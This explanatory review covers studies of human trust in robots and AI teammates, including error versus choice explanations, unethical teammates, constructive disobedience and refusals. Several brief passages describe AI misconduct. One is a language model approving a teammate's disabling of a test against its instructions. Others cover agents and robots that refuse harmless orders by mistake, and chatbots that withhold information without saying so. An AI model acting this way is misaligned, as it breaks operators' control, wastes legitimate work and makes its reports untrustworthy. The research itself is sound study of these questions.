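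Forty-four students took part in two simulated military missions, scouting for enemy troops with a partner who could detect explosives. Half had a virtual soldier as their partner, and the others had a four-legged robot. An experimenter in another room controlled both. In each mission, the partner first steered the student safely past an explosive, but soon afterwards another one exploded a few metres ahead, hurting nobody in the game. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

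Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points. The averages below combine the human and robotic partners.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
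| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before the partner gave an explanation, the explosion lowered students' ratings of the partner's ability most, but it also lowered their ratings of its benevolence and integrity. Those two ratings returned almost to their starting levels when the partner said the explosion was an error, but when it said the explosion was a choice, benevolence fell further and integrity stayed low. The explosion was the same in both missions, so the difference must come from the partner's explanation.

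After the explanations, the partner that made an error scored 1.1 points higher on benevolence than the partner that made a choice, but only 0.2 points higher on ability. A researcher who had asked only about ability would have nearly missed the difference. The average across all 11 questionnaire items was about 3.5 for the partner that made an error and 2.9 for the partner that made a choice.

A difference in expected performance doesn't easily explain the result. A partner with a weak sensor will probably miss other explosives too, and neither explanation included a promise that the next route would be safer. Students might still have expected the partner in a hurry to take more risks whenever the mission fell behind schedule, and Kox and colleagues did not ask for a forecast that could rule this out.

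The wording of the explanations is a bigger problem. The partner that made an error also said "I failed to advise you correctly", while the partner that made a choice admitted no fault. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that the admission may have worked as an apology. An experimenter could separate the effects of the cause and the apology by adding a partner that says it chose the quickest route and was wrong to do so.

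It made no difference whether the partner was a soldier or a robot. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, partly because Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by the results. In research on the trolley problem, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway trolley to kill fewer people, but a robot for failing to divert it. Those findings fit the performance view of machines better than this one does, since the students here seem to have judged both partners by their intentions. But both partners were characters on a screen whom the students could not answer, so they may have seemed more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would.

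The explanations changed ratings, but the experiment did not measure reliance. Students had instructions to stay close to the partner throughout, so they could not act on their doubts. They liked the partner less after a choice than after an error, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly. For the robot, willingness averaged 2.5 out of 5 after the choice and 3.2 after the error.

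*Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to measure behaviour in a similar situation. Seventy-five people searched a virtual-reality maze with an autonomous drone, and could follow or ignore its advice in each room. The researchers wanted to compare people's behaviour after the drone made an error with their behaviour after it made a choice that conflicted with their priorities. But too few people followed the drone's advice for the researchers to carry out the planned analyses. A useful version would first have to give people enough reason to follow the drone, perhaps by making its early advice clearly valuable.

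### Unethical acts by an AI teammate

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined violations that are more clearly wrong than a risky shortcut. In their first study, people read about an AI teammate whose recommendations either followed or broke ethical principles. They trusted the teammate less when its recommendations broke the principles. Which principle it broke affected how unethical they thought it was, but not how much they trusted it.

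In the second study, people worked with a simulated AI teammate that acted unethically, then discussed it in focus groups. They said that the violations had reduced their trust, but that they could still trust the teammate to do its tasks. This resembles the critics' distinction between moral trust and performance trust, and participants drew it in conversation, without a questionnaire that already separated the two. However, someone who distrusts a teammate's ethics but still gives it work behaves much like someone who trusts it fully, so a record of takeovers might not show the loss of trust.

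Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Ethical AI*, compared teams that had an ethical AI teammate with teams that had an unethical one. People with the unethical teammate reported less trust in both it and the team, and neither an apology nor a denial from the teammate restored their trust. Their trust ratings were lower even though the teammate's ethics had no detectable relationship with the team's score, which is the comparison the critics need. Participants may still have expected an AI that breaks rules of conduct to cause trouble for the team later.

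### Priorities that match the person's

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground, and it has saved several lives. Alarcon cites research by Lyons and colleagues in which the system's perceived "benevolence" was an important influence on pilots' trust. This is weak evidence that trust has a moral basis separate from performance, because a system that saves pilots gives them reason to think well of both its purpose and its performance.

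Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied a robot's priorities directly. A person and a robot searched a town for threats, and the robot advised the person at each successive site. The best advice depended on how one weighed safety against saving time. The researchers compared three ways for the robot to handle this trade-off.

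- It assumed that the person's priorities were the same as its own.
- It learned the person's priorities and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but continued to pursue its own.
- It learned the person's priorities and adopted them.

Fifty-four people took part in two experiments. In the first, the robot started with a good estimate of what people wanted, and adopting each person's priorities did not seem to improve trust or performance. In the second, the robot started without such an estimate, and adopting each person's priorities led people to report more trust and rate the team's performance higher, although the team did no better by objective measures.

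Trust therefore rose without any improvement in measured performance, at least when the robot's priorities would otherwise have differed from the person's. But people also thought that the team had performed better. If a robot's advice protects a cautious person but adds a few minutes, that person will consider it the right advice. A defender of the performance view can again count this as better performance, but then no single percentage of correct actions describes the machine, because operators with different priorities would count different actions as correct.

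### An expressive robot and a still one

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's words and errors the same but varied how human it seemed. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For one group, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured agreement. For the other, it gave the same scripted answers without moving.

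Each man talked with the robot and then did two tasks with it. In one, he chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his ranking. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

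Reported trust fell sharply with either version of the robot, and men changed their decisions to match its suggestions less than half as often.

Accounts differ on how much the robot's expressiveness mattered. Topoglu and colleagues' abstract states that it "amplified these effects", and George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University's more cautious account describes a sharp fall in trust for both versions, and a difference in whether that loss affected what people did. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), states that errors damaged trust and influence in both groups, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

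A sensor on the forehead measured brain activity. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions, one of which people use to work out what others intend, and the two regions became more closely coordinated. The researchers did not find this coordination with the still robot. They infer that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social offences and the still robot's as malfunctions. That is plausible, but the other region also responds to uncertainty, so the activity might show that people were puzzled. People can also think about a robot's intentions without concluding that they are bad.

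An expressive robot may also lose more trust because it leads people to expect more than it delivers, as de Visser suggests in Drexel University's account. If so, people still judge the robot by its performance, but against a higher standard, just as they hold an algorithm to a higher standard than a human forecaster.

The results are limited because all the participants were young men and the errors came in the last session, when the men may have been tired. Further analyses with the order varied gave small effects in the same direction. The errors also mixed poor reasoning with poor manners. To separate these, an experimenter could have one robot interrupt people but give sound advice, and another listen politely but give illogical advice. If people followed the rude robot less than a polite one whose advice was equally sound, its manners would have affected their reliance.

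## Whether a machine that refuses an order loses trust

A machine that sometimes refuses orders is harder to predict than one that always obeys. An operator can tell from her order alone what an obedient machine will do next, but she may not foresee a refusal. If people trust machines for their predictability, she should trust a machine less after it refuses.

On other accounts of trust, refusing an order could increase trust. Lee and See define trust by whether the machine will help a person achieve her goals, and refusing a mistaken order may do that better than obeying it. Critics of the performance view would add that she may trust a robot more for following a rule she respects. If people did trust a robot more after it refused an order, that would be evidence against predictability as the main basis of trust, but it would not show whether they valued the robot's competence or its ethics.

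### Constructive disobedience and the guide dog

Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, use "constructive disobedience" to mean refusing an order because it conflicts with a higher rule or with what the person giving it really wants. The main example in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) is the guide dog, which is trained to stay put if its blind handler tells it to cross the road when a car is coming. The dog disobeys the command but serves the handler's purpose of crossing safely. Mirsky argues that designers should give AI teammates the same capacity, because strict obedience limits what they can contribute.

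Mirsky describes a model, developed with Peter Stone, that divides the decision into five steps. A guide robot would have to:

1. keep a standing goal, such as the handler's safety;
2. interpret the immediate command, such as "turn left";
3. infer the plan behind the command, perhaps to reach a shop by the next crossing;
4. check whether that plan conflicts with either the command's purpose or the standing goal;
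5. if it does, propose another route, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

A refusal at the kerb is easy to understand because the handler may hear the car a moment later. The third step allows the robot to object much earlier. In one of Mirsky's examples, the next turn is safe in itself but leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely navigate. If the robot objects at the turn, the handler has no sign of danger and may think the robot is malfunctioning. Mirsky warns that counterintuitive disobedience may reduce people's trust even when the outcome is good.

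Briggs and Wasylyshyn also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The handler at the kerb would withdraw the order on learning about the car, so information alone can settle that dispute. But a nurse who orders a robot to medicate an unwilling patient may know everything the robot knows and still disagree with its refusal. Early studies of trust and disobedience concerned moral dilemmas like the nurse's, while Briggs and Wasylyshyn designed theirs around a dispute about facts, a kind they consider more common.

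### Two robots and a blocked exit

Briggs and Wasylyshyn recruited 60 volunteers from two US Navy warfare centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. Participants read about a test of two warehouse robots. Both obeyed a first order to put a pallet in an empty area. A remote worker then told each to put a pallet in a place that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other apologised, explained that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations, and did not place the pallet. Everyone rated both robots, in varying order, and could reread the descriptions while doing so.

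| Measure | Range | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Intention Scale | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Performance trust (MDMT) | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust (MDMT) | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Short TPS-HRI | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| Single rating of "trustworthy" | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and the difference in willingness to rely on the robots was large (*d* = 0.98). Participants were reluctant to rely on the robot that obeyed and only mildly willing to rely on the one that refused, which scored 4.38, just above the midpoint of the scale. They wished equally for a good way to monitor each robot's decisions.

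The refusing robot scored lower on three items of the TPS-HRI, by 2.18 steps on "perform exactly as instructed", 1.80 on "follows directions" and 0.76 on "predictable". The first two drops merely reflect the refusal itself. The third is expected from the predictability argument, but it is uncertain. Participants differed so much on this item (the standard deviation of the difference was 3.94) that, with 55 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to +0.3. Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar drop in an earlier study, which makes this one more likely to be real. If it is, people trusted the refusing robot more despite finding it less predictable.

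Among the five parts of the MDMT, the refusing robot led by 1.10 points for competence and 0.99 for ethics, but by only 0.15 for reliability. A defender of the performance view can accept this, because a robot that detects the exit is more competent than one that blocks it. The result mainly counts against treating obedience as a measure of performance.

Part of the gain in trust may have come from the robot's explanation rather than its refusal. The robot that refused told the worker about a hazard, while the one that obeyed said only "Okay". On the TPS-HRI, the refusing robot outscored the other most on "provides appropriate information" (by 4.16 steps) and "provides feedback" (by 2.69). If all 14 items count equally, these two contributed about 0.49 of the 1.00-point difference in the total ((4.16 + 2.69)/14). To help separate the causes, a study could add a robot that obeyed but warned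 that the pallet was blocking an exit, and another that refused without giving a reason.

The scenario also made the refusal easy to approve of. Participants read that the place was in front of an emergency exit, so they knew the robot was right. They had no pallet to move and lost nothing by the refusal. They only read about the robots and did not have to choose one to work with.

### A robot that was too busy to help

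People reacted very differently when a robot refused them in the middle of a task. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute game in which they searched a burning building with a robot. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a shared fire because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," and the others read that the robot could not come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 nine times during the game.

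| Moment | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Last rating of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups. By the end, players who had read the explanation had regained 98% of the lost trust, compared with 51% for the others. The robot behaved identically in both groups after the refusal, so the difference came from the message.

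The explanation did little to reduce the initial fall in trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to rejection and consider the reason later. Players also had no evidence of the evacuation beyond what the robot told them, and may have wanted to see it helping again before they believed it. The explanation may then have let them treat the refusal as an exception and give more weight to the robot's later help.

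Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose over the game in the group given an explanation and fell in the group told "I'm busy". This supports the critics' view that a refusal can make people doubt whether a robot is working with them, as well as what it can do. Total scores on Schaefer's questionnaire show a less clear difference between the groups. They fell by 6.35 points after "I'm busy" and by 5.79 after the explanation. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so testing a polite refusal without a reason would show how much of the explanation's benefit came from politeness.

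The warehouse and firefighting results can both be right because the researchers made different comparisons. Suppose people start with a trust of 8 in any robot, which falls to 6 if the robot refuses an order and to 4 if it blocks an emergency exit. People then trust the refusing robot 2 points more than the blocking robot, but 2 points less than they did before it refused. Briggs and Wasylyshyn made the first comparison, and Webb and colleagues made the second. Neither study shows whether the firefighting robot would have kept more trust by abandoning the evacuee to help the player.

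Readers of the warehouse story could also see why the robot refused, while players could not see the person leaving the building. The refusal had no consequences for the readers, but the players had to wait next to a fire. An experimenter could study these differences separately by letting some players see the evacuee and having the robot stop its task to help other players. Trust ratings before and after each event would then show whether refusal lowers trust and whether obedience would have lowered it further.

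Explanations may not help in every dispute. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) found that trust was higher in human-robot conflicts when users had more control over the conflict, but that the robot's explanations had no significant effect. If this holds more widely, people may accept a refusal more easily when they can overrule it. Supervisory control normally lets the operator do so, but Webb and colleagues' players had to wait.

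### Disagreement about what is right

In a moral dilemma, people may understand a robot's reason and still reject it. In 2023, Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips studied such dilemmas, using robots whose orders put them in situations where both acting and not acting could break a norm. According to Briggs and Wasylyshyn's summary of one result, trust correlates with whether the robot's decision matches the person's own moral position. If so, the same refusal could raise one operator's trust and lower another's, even if both expected the same performance from the robot.

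Malle and Phillips also compared justifying a decision with explaining what caused it. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, report that justifications based on moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, but correct causal explanations did not. For example, a care robot that refused to give a drug could explain that the patient had shaken her head, or justify the refusal by saying that patients have a right to refuse treatment.

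People can still trust a robot after disagreeing with what it did. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants on robots that had to break one norm to uphold another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robots' perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's action. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for one act while still valuing its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

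Defenders of the performance view could explain this through predictability. A nurse who learns that the robot puts consent first can predict what it will do with the next unwilling patient, even if she dislikes the rule. She learns less about future cases from a causal explanation about one patient's gesture. An experimenter could test this by asking people to predict the robot's later decisions and checking whether a justification still raises trust among those whose predictions did not improve.

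A robot may have both a moral and a practical reason to refuse an order. In an example from Hanson and colleagues, Alice asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can guess his computer password. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, Alice might conclude that a stronger robot would help her. If it says only that the act is wrong, she might overestimate its strength. The researchers varied how wrong and how difficult an order was, from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her, and asked people which reply they preferred. They conclude that robots should consistently include the moral reason. The study measured people's preferences, so the effect on trust remains to be tested.

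A robot can also follow its refusal with something useful. In the warehouse, it might offer to put the pallet on the other side of the stack. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) suggest in *Beyond Justification* that such "constructive elaborations" may make a refusing robot seem more trustworthy.

Another paper, *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), compared an offer of this kind with an expression of concern. Its 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine, read ten short stories in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate that was too heavy for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused but offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley. Participants judged the offer safest and the expression of concern most empathic. As in the Navy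 study, the larger difference in trust was between refusing and obeying a dangerous order.

### Refusals by language models

Language models that work as teammates already refuse some requests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether models resist unsafe pressure from teammates and report misconduct. The leading models passed at least 93% of these tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted the pressure in 75% of tests.

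Disobedience can be hard to classify. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus had instructions to allow no changes to a software project's tests, but one test was wrong and rejected correct code. A teammate who wanted to finish on time switched that test off and asked for approval. The model approved the change three times, although it refused every time in tasks where switching off a check could harm someone. The researchers count the approvals as failures because the model broke its instructions. Someone who cared only about working software might call them constructive disobedience. A person's trust in the model could depend on whether she wrote the rule or was waiting for the software.

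Studies suggest that users often dislike refusals even when there is a reason for them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or harmful motive for a request and then rate a chatbot's reply. Participants preferred full compliance whatever the motive. The best-received alternative was partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave general information without usable details and did not say it was withholding anything. Partial compliance produced less than half as many negative perceptions as a flat refusal.

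Partial compliance may be popular partly because it hides the refusal. An operator who later learned that a machine had left out part of what she asked for without telling her might lose more trust than if it had openly refused. Zheng and colleagues collected ratings immediately after each reply, so they could not detect such a loss.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people an AI system's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The system refused to answer none, two (11%) or four (22%) of the questions, and answered the rest with a mixture of correct and false answers. People rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. When the system refused two questions, giving a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals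 from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

People disliked the refusals, but the refusals did not significantly change their overall opinion of the system, a score that combined trustworthiness with competence, warmth and usefulness. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. People rated the system's other answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

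These refusals differ from constructive disobedience because the system declined for lack of knowledge, not to prevent harm. The combined score could also hide opposite changes, such as a system seeming less useful but more honest. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how language models phrase refusals of harmful requests but leaves the effect of each style on trust to future user studies.

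### When the refusal is a mistake

The Navy employees and the Ukrainian participants judged only refusals of dangerous orders. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that the gain in trust may be precarious. If a robot also refused harmless orders, or missed some hazards, people might trust it less than one that always obeyed. They were collecting data on such errors when they published their 2025 results.

Mistaken refusals could reverse the gain, as a calculation with illustrative values shows. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous, and refuses 9 of those 10. Compared with a robot that always obeys, it gains 4 units of the operator's trust for each correct refusal and loses 1 for each mistaken refusal.

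| Share of harmless orders refused | Mistaken refusals | Share of refusals that are correct | Net change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | +36 |
| 1% | about 10 | 47% | +26 |
| 3.6% | about 36 | 20% | 0 |
| 5% | about 50 | 15% | −14 |

At the break-even point, the robot correctly handles more than 96% of harmless orders, yet four out of five of its refusals are mistakes. If only 1 order in 1,000 were dangerous, the break-even point would drop from wrongly refusing 3.6% of harmless orders to wrongly refusing about 0.4%. A robot that can refuse orders therefore has to be more accurate in a safer workplace. It also has to show that its refusals are right, because an operator who can't see the hazard may count a correct refusal as a mistake.

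A robot that refuses dangerous orders could also lose more trust than an obedient one when it misses a hazard. Someone who knows that a robot obeys every order has to check each order herself. If she has instead watched a robot refuse nine dangerous orders, she may stop checking and blame the robot when it carries out a tenth.

Kuzmenko and Shvai built EED Gym, a simulation for training software agents to decide when to refuse an order. An agent receives orders of uncertain risk from a simulated person and can obey, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. In one comparison, an agent that always obeyed ended with an average simulated trust of 0.16 out of 1, while a trained agent that refused about 19 times per episode ended with 0.98. About 22% of the trained agent's refusals were unjustified.

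This does not show that people would tolerate so many mistakes. In the simulation's trust equation, trust decays steadily, but safety violations are the only events that lower it. Refusing a harmless order does not directly lower trust, and an explained refusal can even raise it. Kuzmenko and Shvai took the strengths of these effects from their written stories, which contained no harmless orders, so they had no ratings of mistaken refusals.

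In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) penalize mistaken refusals. Their game has a leader, like a guide dog's handler, who proposes actions, and a follower, like the dog, that obeys or refuses. The follower gains 1 point for refusing a harmful order and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one. In the version for training software, it also loses 1 for obeying a harmful order. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower always knows which orders are harmful, and show that it can then prevent harm and still let the leader reach the goal whenever a safe path exists.

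A real machine would often be unsure whether an order is harmful. If the chance of harm is *p*, the follower can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from refusing and −*p* from obeying, so it should refuse when *p* is above 1/3. A handler at a busy road would surely want it to refuse at a much lower risk. Raising the penalty for obeying a harmful order from 1 to 98 would lower the threshold to 1%, but 99 in 100 orders at that threshold would be harmless. The designer can therefore make the follower safer only by accepting more mistaken refusals, which may make its handler trust it less.

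Even correct refusals could wear out a handler's patience. Hornig and Mirsky describe "safety traps", in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless one leads back to the same kind of situation. The follower can keep preventing harm indefinitely while the leader makes no progress, as when a guide dog and its handler are on a traffic island and the traffic never stops. They add that such a trap is especially dangerous if the follower makes mistakes. If it failed to refuse 1% of harmful orders, the chance of at least one failure in 100 such orders would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.
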